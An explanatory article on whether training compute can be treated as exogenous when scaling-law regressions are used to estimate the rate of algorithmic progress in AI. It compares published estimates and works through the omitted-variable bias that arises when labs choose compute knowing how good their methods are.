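# Whether training compute is exogenous in scaling-law estimates of AI progress

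## What does it mean for training compute to be exogenous?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It has grown very fast while training methods have also improved. To estimate how much each contributed to AI progress, researchers usually fit a statistical relation between performance, training compute and release date across a set of released models, then attribute any improvement that compute does not account for to better methods.

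This procedure works only if training compute is exogenous, which in econometrics means, roughly, that it is unrelated to the unmeasured factors that also affect how good a model is. It may not be, because AI labs choose how much compute to use, often when they already know a good deal about how well their methods work.

### Compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model predicts the next token in a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on its parameters, numbers that the developer adjusts during training by running the model over a large body of text and shifting them so that the correct next token becomes a little more probable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations this takes. A prediction needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations for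 a model with N parameters. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as many, another 4N. Over D tokens of text, training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6ND

DeepMind introduced Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in 2022. DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Two common measures of performance are loss and benchmark scores. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, and it falls as the model improves. A benchmark score is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a fixed test, such as MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions.

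A scaling law is a fitted formula that links loss or score to the size of the training effort. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives β as around 0.37, based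 on experiments. At that value, one per cent more data shrinks the data term by about 0.37 per cent, and twice the data shrinks it by about 23 per cent.

All five constants are specific to one training method, so a better architecture or cleaner text would change them. Many studies of progress also replace N and D with the single number C, which makes the way a lab splits its compute between parameters and data part of its method too. That split can matter a lot. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute budget but scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

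### From a regression to a rate of progress

The simplest estimate of progress is a regression, that is, a best-fitting straight-line relation:

P = a + k log₁₀ C + bt + ε

P is performance, measured on a scale where it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The release date t is in years, a is a constant, and the error ε includes every other cause of performance. Suppose the fit gives k = 10 and b = 5. Then ten times the compute adds 10 points, and a year of better methods adds 5 points with compute unchanged.

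Getting those 5 points from compute alone would have taken half of a tenfold step on the logarithmic scale, or 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times as much compute. A lab that waits a year can therefore reach the old score with about a third of the compute. In general, the yearly factor is 10^(b/k), or e^(b/k) with natural logarithms, so the rate of algorithmic progress is the date coefficient b divided by the compute coefficient k. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this regression as one of several methods. The earlier *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the date inside the scaling law, takes the same ratio for parameters and for data, and adds the two rates. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, which is also close to a threefold reduction per year.

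Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, which is how much performance a lab's methods get from a given amount of compute. If algorithmic quality triples in a year, training with 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves the same performance as training with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP did a year ago.

Small errors in k, the estimated effect of compute, become larger errors in the estimate of algorithmic progress because k is in the denominator of an exponent. If b is still 5 but k is 5 instead of 10, the yearly factor is ten instead of three.

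Economists have long measured productivity in a similar way. They start from a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, apply the standard one to AI research:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

In this formula, K is computing capital, L is the number of researchers, Y is research output and A is productivity. (A, L and α have different meanings in the scaling law.) Douglas and Verstyuk set the elasticity α at 0.20. Suppose that computing capital grows by 10 per cent, staff by 5 per cent and output by 8 per cent. The inputs account for 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 percentage points of the growth in output, and the remaining 2 points are counted as growth in productivity. This remainder is called the residual, the part of an outcome that the measured inputs do not explain.

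In the AI regression, the residual in this sense is bt + ε, where bt is what all labs gained over time and ε is what is specific to one model. AI researchers then divide b by k to express the shared gains in units of compute. But the residual doesn't identify what caused those gains. A co-author of Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, writing in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks that better training data may account for most of what the field calls algorithmic progress. Any error in k also ends up in the residual.

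### Exogenous and endogenous

An input to a regression is exogenous if it is unrelated to the unmeasured causes of the outcome. For training compute the condition is

Cov(log C, ε) = 0

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. An input that fails the condition is endogenous.

Whether training compute is exogenous therefore depends on what ε contains. Part of ε is luck and measurement error, which make the estimate of k less precise but do not bias it as long as they are unrelated to model size. Another part is a lab's skill relative to other labs in the same year. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues lets algorithmic quality depend only on the date, which taken literally means that every lab has the same methods at any one time. Whitfill objects that this would rule out Anthropic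 having better algorithms than its rival xAI, and the co-author who wrote in the Epoch AI newsletter concedes that labs are clearly not equal. But compute can be exogenous even if some labs are far better than others, provided that the better ones do not systematically train larger or smaller models. Whitfill doubts that this condition holds, because labs choose their compute after seeing how their methods perform, for example in smaller experiments.

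The date term gives only limited protection here, because compute and date rise together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes an estimate that training compute in notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. The regression can separate the effects of compute and date only through models that were larger or smaller than usual when they came out, and labs chose those differences in size.

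Training compute is exogenous in a scaling-law estimate if it is unrelated to the unmeasured factors that also affect performance, such as the quality of a lab's methods. This doesn't depend on whether the lab chose the amount. Suppose a parent company sets its lab's budget and gives more chips to whichever team had the best results last year. The lab's compute is endogenous even though the lab had no say, because the budget follows the quality of its methods. If a lab's managers instead size each run by how many chips happen to be free that month, compute may be exogenous even though they chose it. Hoffmann and colleagues note that labs often know their compute budget in advance, from the number of chips they have and how long they can use them. But this doesn't explain why a lab had that many chips, so a budget known in advance could still be endogenous.

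A good fit does not show that compute is exogenous, either. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, relate the scores of 809 released models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute goes with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of a right answer, enough to take a model from 50 to about 69 per cent. They call compute "a strong predictor" of performance, meaning that someone who knows a new model's compute can make a decent guess at its score. But estimating algorithmic progress requires knowing how the score would change if the same lab used ten times the compute with the same methods. If skilled labs tend to train larger models, compute also reflects the lab's skill, which helps predict scores but biases estimates of the effect of compute itself.

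A scaling law can also predict badly when compute is exogenous. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, when fitted to smaller training runs, predicts the loss of larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. A formula with the wrong shape can fail this way even if an experimenter set the size of every run.

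### Controlled sweeps and tables of released models

The surest way to make compute exogenous is to set it experimentally, by training many models with one method and varying only the scale. In one part of their study, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of different sizes at each. The method was the same throughout, so no run got more compute because its method was better. Douglas and Verstyuk say that researchers can, within the limits of their resources, treat model size and data as "exogenously controlled in experiments".

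Even when experimenters set both the training method and the amount of data, the quality of the method can vary with the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) whatever the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this makes short runs look worse than they would with a schedule fitted to their length. They think this contributed to the earlier advice to put most extra compute into larger models and little into more data.

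A sweep also covers only the methods that the experimenter tries, at scales the experimenter can afford. To measure a decade of progress across the industry, most researchers have used observational data, meaning tables of models that labs released for their own reasons. Model families fall between sweeps and observational data. For example, Meta released several sizes of each generation of its Llama models, with much the same recipe within a generation. In the 2025 study, Ho and colleagues estimate an average compute coefficient of 0.168 on their capability scale from three such families, against 0.22 when they fit one line through all models. They expect the larger figure to be too high because it also includes the effect of improvements in method. The single line has no date term, so the gap between the two figures reflects progress over time as well as any differences between labs. The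 family figure also rests on only four models per family.

An invented example shows the effect of differences between labs alone. Two labs each release two models in the same year. For both labs, ten times the compute raises a model's score by 10 points. The stronger lab's methods add another 10 points at any scale, and it also trains larger models.

| Lab | Training compute (FLOP) | Points from compute | Points from skill | Score |
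|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10²³ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Weaker | 10²⁴ | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Stronger | 10²⁴ | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Stronger | 10²⁵ | 30 | 10 | 40 |

An analyst who sees only compute and scores will find that the best-fitting line rises by 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, when the truth is 10. Between the smallest model and the largest, compute grows a hundredfold, which is worth 20 points, and the lab changes, which is worth 10. The line puts all 30 down to compute. (Had the weaker lab trained the larger models, the slope would have come out at 5.)

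The mistake also biases the estimated rate of progress. If both labs repeat the exercise a year later with ten times the compute and methods that are 5 points better, every score rises by 15 points. With a slope of 15, compute seems to account for the whole rise, so the date coefficient is zero. The analyst then reports no algorithmic progress, even though the compute needed for a given score fell about threefold.

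An analyst could not detect the problem from the regression output. In the first year's data, compute explains 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The errors around the fitted line have zero covariance with compute, but least squares, the usual fitting method, always produces that result. The true errors include the labs' skill, which is correlated with compute. Exogeneity is an assumption about the true errors, so examining the fitted ones cannot confirm it.

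If the analyst knew which lab made which model, comparing each lab only with itself would recover the right slope of 10. Mertens and colleagues do something similar by giving each major developer its own constant, which removes the effect of any skill a lab brings equally to all its models. But after accounting for compute, period and developer, they still find that the major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. The slope would still be biased if labs gave their larger budgets to their better recipes.

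## What do the published estimates assume about compute?

Published studies of algorithmic progress estimate the effect of compute in different ways, and each relies on a different version of the assumption that compute is exogenous. Their central estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance range from about threefold to sixtyfold, partly because their assumptions differ.

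### One level of quality at each date

The usual starting point is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. They gathered results from around 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves, which gave them 231 models with known loss, publication date, parameter count and training data size. The losses are for text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older standard test collection. The main fit uses at most three models per paper, which removes about 50 of the 231.

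They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both of its terms shrink with time:

L = (A/N^α) e^(−gt) + (B/D^β) e^(−ht)

Here t is the publication date in years from a reference year, and g and h are the rates at which better methods shrink the parameter term and the data term. (They left out E, the loss of an ideal predictor, because they could not estimate it well from their data.) A year of progress cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of e^(g/α + h/β). The fitted values imply that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold reduction a year (1.8 to 6.3). Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, gives a much wider interval for the yearly reduction, 1.5 to 64, based on updated data, in a 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

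The exponents α and β are estimated correctly only if size was unrelated to the quality of methods among models of the same date. The study contains evidence that methods differed widely among such models. About 103 of the models are transformers, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models now use. The other 127 are mostly recurrent networks, an older design. In a side analysis, Ho and colleagues gave transformers a separate factor and found that the architecture improved performance as much as multiplying compute by about 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The main equation nevertheless treats a transformer and a recurrent network from 2019 as equally good. If the teams that switched to transformers also trained larger models, the fit attributes some of the transformer's advantage to size.

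Ho and colleagues warn in general terms that better algorithms and larger scale arrived together, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Gains that grow with compute, like those in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, would also end up in the date trend.

Their statistical checks cannot rule out bias from the way labs chose model sizes. One check compares about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The preferred version explains about 91 per cent of the variation in the held-out losses, and the ten best versions together give a similar halving time of 7.8 months. This check guards against an equation that is too flexible, but bias from the labs' choices affects the model left out as much as the rest. The confidence interval has the same limit, because it measures how much the estimate would vary with another sample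 of models that labs chose in the same way.

The study also attributes 60 to 95 per cent of past gains to compute and the rest to algorithms. That split uses the same exponents, so any error in them also affects the split.

### A constant for each developer

Mertens and colleagues drop the assumption that all labs are equal. Their equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

where y is a model's MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer. Each release period has its own constant δ, and each large developer has its own constant ν. Economists call such constants fixed effects. The 809 models date from October 2022 to March 2025 and come mostly from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they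 answer, because their data do not include the compute spent on answering.

The compute coefficient β is 0.79. The constant for the last period is 0.69 higher than for the first, and 10^(0.69/0.79) gives the reported 7.5-fold saving in compute from shared progress. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the saving is roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the constant for the middle period is already 0.70 higher than for the first, so the fit shows no shared progress between the middle period and the last.

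Mertens and colleagues' best-known finding is that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier. They compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two, while compute grew by a factor of about 5,000, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. Multiplying 3.7 by the estimated coefficient, 0.79, gives a contribution from compute of 2.9, more than the whole rise. Any error in the coefficient therefore carries over to the contribution attributed to compute. When they fit the equation to only the larger half of the major developers' models, the coefficient is 0.47, and compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5. The growth in compute is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute and the figure relies on an outsider's estimate.

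A developer's constant controls for whatever the developer brings to all its models throughout the two and a half years, such as experienced staff, a store of clean text or good engineering. But only ten developers, which account for 122 of the 809 models, have their own constant. Mertens and colleagues sort the rest into three groups by the average compute of their models and give each group one constant. Differences in skill between developers in the same group can therefore still bias the slope.

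There are also fewer separate decisions about compute in the data than there are models. Many leaderboard entries are adaptations of an existing model, and 770 entries come from 211 base models. An adaptation gets its base model's token count, so dozens of entries can have nearly the same compute but different scores.

Even for the ten major developers, compute can be correlated with factors the constant does not capture. If a lab saves its best recipe for its flagship model, the estimated slope is too steep. Labs also train small models on the outputs of large ones, which raises the small models' scores for their compute and makes the slope too shallow. The 41-fold spread in efficiency within developers is large enough for either effect to matter, since it equals about 1.3 points on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.79 for a tenfold increase in compute. The regression does not show how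 much of that spread is correlated with compute.

Mertens and colleagues looked for such a link between developers by comparing each developer's efficiency with the average size of its models relative to others of the same period. Developers whose models were ten times larger had an efficiency factor 6.6 points lower, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The factors range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to 60.5 for Microsoft, where 1 is the level of small developers. If the difference is real, more efficient developers train smaller models, and a regression without developer constants would understate the effect of compute.

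But this comparison is not an independent test, because a developer's efficiency is what remains of its scores after subtracting the estimated effect of compute. If the estimated slope is too steep, developers with large models have too much subtracted and look inefficient even if they are not. A negative correlation between size and efficiency could therefore reflect a real difference between developers or an error in the slope.

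The slope changes a good deal with the sample. It is 0.89 for all 122 models from major developers, 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. Applying the same conversion to each set of coefficients gives shared progress over the same 1.6 years of about 2-fold for all 122, 1.7-fold for the smaller half and 51-fold for the larger half. Each half contains only 61 models, and the period constants for all 122 and for the smaller half are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The differences could arise because log-odds do not rise linearly with log compute, or because labs size large models differently from small ones. Either way, 7.5 is an average over models for which the same method gives very different answers.

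### Slopes borrowed from model families

A single benchmark can compare models only within a limited range of capability, because weak models score near zero and strong ones near the maximum. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores from 179 models. The fit doesn't use compute or dates. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

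To get from capability to algorithmic progress, they wrote

capability = k ln C + b

where b stands for the quality of a model's methods. With k fixed at 0.168, the average slope within Meta's three Llama generations, they calculated b for every other model as capability minus k ln C. Among the models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) gives a saving of about sixfold a year.

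Here compute has to be exogenous only within a model family. That is easier to believe than exogeneity across the whole industry, since Meta applied much the same methods to every size. But the estimate also assumes that compute helps OpenAI's or Google's models exactly as much as it helped Meta's. The estimates differ even among the three Llama generations. The first gives k = 0.18 and fivefold progress, the second 0.20 and fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and twentyfold. Ho and colleagues do not know why the slope for Llama 3.1 is so low. With the uncertainty in each trend included, the estimated progress ranges from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50.

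The choice of benchmarks also matters. *AI Cartography* (2026) relates model size to several separate abilities, controlling for who contributed each model. Larger models perform better overall, but the slopes differ so much between abilities that the paper calls an average scaling law misleading. The same models could therefore give a different k if the mix of benchmarks changed.

The appendix of the 2025 study compares estimates that use the same capability scale but treat compute differently. Fitting one line through all models, with no date term, gives k = 0.22 and a saving of 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold a year, depending on which models define the frontier. Regressing on compute and date together gives 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40. The date coefficient in that regression is 0.37, which implies a k of only about 0.12. The first approach assumes that compute is unrelated to the quality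 of training methods across all years, which is certainly false. The second assumes that they are unrelated among models of the same date, as the 2024 study also does. Switching from the first approach to the second roughly halves the estimated effect of compute and raises the estimated rate of progress about sixfold.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also take their slope from model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measure performance by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. They note that the ratio of training data to parameters changes with model size within a family, whereas labs have probably kept it steadier as they scaled up over the years. Part of the gain from size in a family may therefore come from a better balance between data and parameters. To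 correct for this, they replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. Ho's review gives their result as about threefold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. It is meant to cover all training, including post-training, the further training a model receives after learning to predict text. Ho thinks the existing estimates miss much of the progress in post-training, because labs publish little about how much compute it uses. This gap has grown since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. If the data omit some of the compute behind that rise, the regressions count that compute's effect as better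 methods.

Ho argues for a rate of progress of at least several times a year, partly because different approaches support it and Ho doubts that this is a coincidence. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if their errors were independent. But the approaches use many of the same released models and often the same compute figures, and none of them controls for how labs chose their compute. Ho accepts that Whitfill's objection on this last point could be devastating for the 2024 estimate.

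The review also compares two OpenAI models trained with the same compute. On MMLU, gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3, which is good evidence that methods improved. Ho converts this improvement into a two- to fivefold yearly saving in compute. The conversion depends on how much extra compute would have raised GPT-3's score, which Ho takes from the trend across other GPT models. OpenAI chose the compute for those models too, so the yearly estimate does not avoid the problem.

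### Models chosen for their efficiency

The highest rates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, estimates how quickly the training compute that later developers need to reach a given score falls. It uses models from March 2023 to September 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, the analysis selects the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute over time gives the rate for that level. The median across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

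This method doesn't regress performance on compute. It can describe how fast the least compute known to reach a given score has fallen without assuming that compute is exogenous, and that may be all a regulator worried about the spread of dangerous models needs to know. Interpreting the result as the rate at which methods improved does require that assumption.

The sample includes only models that set a record by reaching their score with little compute, and it excludes less efficient ones. The selected models therefore combine low compute with a large ε, which represents their unmeasured advantages. These can include a better recipe, but also luck on the benchmarks, training on a larger model's outputs, or an underestimate of the compute used.

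Such a record can fall even if methods don't improve, because more models have had a chance to break it. Between February and September 2025, for example, 15 models reached 45 index points, and six of them set records. Suppose that methods did not improve in those months, and that the compute models needed followed a lognormal distribution with the same spread as within developers in the data of Mertens and colleagues. Of the 15 models, the one that needed the least compute would then be expected to need about a twelfth as much as a typical one. The fitted line for records at that level falls about 300-fold over the period, so this effect could account for a substantial part of the decline but not all of it.

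The starting point of a series is also selected, because the first model to reach a new score is often one whose developer spent heavily to get there. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. MIRI's analysis notes that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. It also reports that the decline in compute remains very steep when any single record-setter is left out of this series, so Grok 3 alone does not explain it. Across the main set of score levels, the yearly rates range from about 2 to 30,000. The overall estimate of catch-up progress is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

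The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues includes a similar exercise on its own capability scale, with a median of 10-fold a year and a range of 2 to 400. They consider it less reliable than their main method and illustrate why with GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. Their main method shows the effect of selection more directly. When they follow the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises from sixfold to ninefold a year, with the same formula and value of k.

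Other papers often quote these results together. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for estimates of past algorithmic progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. These estimates cover different sets of models and depend on different conditions, so the range is not a margin of error around one quantity.

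| Estimate | Models and measure | Yearly saving in compute | What has to be true of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023; loss | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3; later 1.5 to 64) | Among models of the same date, size is unrelated to the quality of methods |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025; MMLU-Pro | About 3.5-fold (7.5-fold over 1.6 years) | Within a period, and within a major developer or a group of smaller ones, compute is unrelated to the quality of methods |
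| Ho and colleagues, 2025: single line | Combined benchmarks | 2.7- to 3.5-fold | Compute is unrelated to the quality of methods across all dates |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: compute and date | Combined benchmarks | 20-fold (7 to 40) | Among models of the same date, compute is unrelated to the quality of methods |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: families | Combined benchmarks; slope from Llama | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Methods are the same across sizes of Llama, and compute helps other labs' models equally |
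| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizon; slope from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | About 3-fold (2 to 40) | Methods are the same across sizes in both families, and compute helps other labs' models equally |
| MIRI | Record-efficient models, 2023–2025; ten benchmarks | 16- to 60-fold | Nothing, as a description of catch-up; as a rate of improvement in methods, later record-setters must owe no more to luck, selection or uncounted compute than earlier ones |
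| Ho's review for Epoch AI | Judgement based on several estimates | 10-fold (2 to 50) | The biases in the underlying estimates are small or roughly cancel |

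## Which way is the estimate wrong if labs choose compute knowing how good their methods are?

Several of these estimates assume that, among models of the same date, compute is unrelated to the quality of methods. In a note from August 2025, Whitfill worked out that the estimated rate of progress is too low if labs with better methods train larger models, and too high if they train smaller ones. Both patterns are plausible, but the evidence weakly favours smaller models, which would make the estimates too high. Whitfill also tentatively suggests that the 2024 study overstates progress by a factor of nine, but that figure conflicts with the note's formulas.

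### A term for each lab's own quality

In the scaling law of Ho and colleagues, better methods act like extra data and extra parameters. Training on D tokens at time t works as well as training on D e^(rt) tokens would have worked in the reference year, where r is the yearly rate of progress. Every lab gets the same multiplier. Whitfill adds a term ε that differs between labs, so that D tokens count as

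D e^(rt + ε)

A lab with ε = 0.7 gets about twice as much out of each token as the average lab at the same date, since e^0.7 ≈ 2. The trend rt captures steady change over time, so ε averages zero and is uncorrelated with the date.

To keep the algebra short, Whitfill considers only data. The note assumes that models have so many parameters that more would not help, and that an ideal predictor would have a loss of zero. (The same argument works for parameters.) Taking logarithms then gives

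ln L = ln B − β ln D − βrt − βε

An analyst can observe the loss, the amount of data and the date, but not ε. The analyst therefore fits

ln L = constant − β̂ ln D − ĥt

and reports r̂ = ĥ/β̂ as the rate of progress. The hats mark estimates. Leaving out ε creates what econometricians call an omitted-variable problem.

Let g be the yearly growth of ln D (a different g from the one in the equation of Ho and colleagues), V the variance of ln D around its trend, and c the covariance of ln D with ε. In a large sample, the estimates are

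β̂ = β(1 + c/V)

ĥ = β(r − g·c/V)

The ratio c/V measures how the quality of methods changes with scale among models of the same date. If it is 0.25, a lab that uses 1 per cent more data than its rivals has methods that are about 0.25 per cent better, and β̂ includes that advantage in the estimated effect of data.

The date coefficient shifts in the opposite direction. Log loss falls by β(r + g) a year in total, and the regression gets this total right because ε is unrelated to the date. Anything that it wrongly adds to the contribution of data, it takes away from the contribution of methods. Dividing one coefficient by the other gives the error in the rate of progress:

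r̂ − r = −(r + g)·c/(V + c)

Whitfill proves that this error has the opposite sign to c if datasets grow over time, more data helps, methods improve, and c is greater than −V. The last condition means that labs with more data must also have a larger amount of effective data, even if their methods are somewhat worse.

### How large the error can be

Suppose that compute is the only input, that the true rate of progress is threefold a year (r = ln 3), and that compute grows fourfold a year (g = ln 4), close to the trend quoted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year.

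Let V be 4, which means that a typical model's compute differs from the trend by a factor of about seven. This is realistic. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. If compute is lognormally distributed, that implies a variance in log compute of about 4.8 before removing the trend.

| c | Quality of methods at a lab with ten times the compute, same date | Estimated effect of compute, relative to the truth | Estimated yearly progress (truth: 3-fold) |
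|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.3 times as good | 0.5 | 36-fold |
| −1 | 0.6 times as good | 0.75 | 6.9-fold |
| 0 | Equal | 1 | 3-fold |
| 1 | 1.8 times as good | 1.25 | 1.8-fold |
| 2 | 3.2 times as good | 1.5 | 1.3-fold |

Negative values of c distort the estimate more than positive ones because V + c is in the denominator. As c approaches −V, the estimated effect of compute approaches zero and the estimated rate of progress grows without limit. If c exceeds about 3.2, the analyst would report that methods are getting worse. The earlier example of two labs, in which the analyst found no progress, has c/V = 0.5.

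If the quality of methods varies as much as it does between models from the same developer in Mertens and colleagues' data, a correlation of only about 0.34 between size and quality is enough for a covariance of 1.

For a given correlation between compute and the quality of methods, the error is larger when labs at the same date choose similar amounts of compute. An earlier study of image classifiers had this problem. In a comment on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about the study, one of the researchers says that including more models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would have helped substantially. More than half of the models used the same training set.

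Whitfill also ran a simulation with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, setting β to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45 per cent a year, about half of what Ho and colleagues found. Whitfill then drew random values of ε 1,000 times for each level of correlation between ε and log data. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93 per cent at −0.5. These results correspond to values of c/V of about 0.25 and −0.25, the same as in the rows for c = 1 and c = −1 above.

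Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on the assumed distribution of ε, especially its variance. The simulation confirms the algebra and shows that moderate correlations can matter. But Whitfill chose the correlation, so the simulation can't show what it is among real labs.

### Do better labs train larger or smaller models?

Whitfill argues that the covariance is positive because firms with the largest datasets tend to be good at data engineering, and firms that are good at data engineering also tend to have good algorithms.

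Good methods may also lead labs to train larger models. Epoch AI's newsletter *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* calls this the performance effect: if a given amount of compute now produces a better model, a large training run is worth more. Its main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. But the date term already absorbs this trend, and the trend does not show that labs with better methods used more compute than other labs at the same date. The newsletter's example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek fits the opposite pattern. DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models.

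The covariance could be negative because a lab with better methods needs less compute. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic's algorithms are so much better than xAI's that Anthropic can release the better model with a modest amount of data, even if xAI uses a massive amount. If Anthropic only wants to have the leading model, it has no reason to use more data.

On its own, this example violates the last condition of the theorem. Anthropic's better methods more than make up for its smaller dataset, so c is below −V. An analyst who compared only these two labs would therefore conclude that more data makes models worse. In the published regressions, more compute is associated with better models, so such cases cannot dominate their samples.

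GPT-5 may be a real case. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Around September 2024, researchers had developed post-training techniques for reasoning models that made it possible to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The new techniques could then have matched its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

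According to Epoch AI, applying these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experimental compute than OpenAI could spare under pressure from its rivals, so it used a smaller model. OpenAI therefore combined a better method with a smaller training run. Some of this belongs to the shared date trend, since other labs adopted reasoning methods too. The pattern also extended beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest models were often not the best. Most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute of the largest training runs grew fivefold a year.

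Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6, once it had learned how to scale up post-training. The sign of c can therefore change over time, even for one lab.

Which sign to expect depends on how much more effective compute a lab wants when its methods improve. Suppose that a lab's methods become twice as good, so that each unit of effective compute costs half as much:

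- If the lab has a fixed performance target, it needs the same effective compute as before and halves its training compute, which makes c negative.
- If it spends a fixed budget, its training compute does not change, and c is zero.
- If the improvement persuades it to more than double its effective compute, its training compute rises, and c is positive.

Epoch AI similarly expects efficiency gains to raise economy-wide spending on compute as long as AI keeps opening up new uses, and to lower it once the market is saturated. US spending on computers followed this course as a share of GDP, rising to about 1 per cent by 2000 and then falling.

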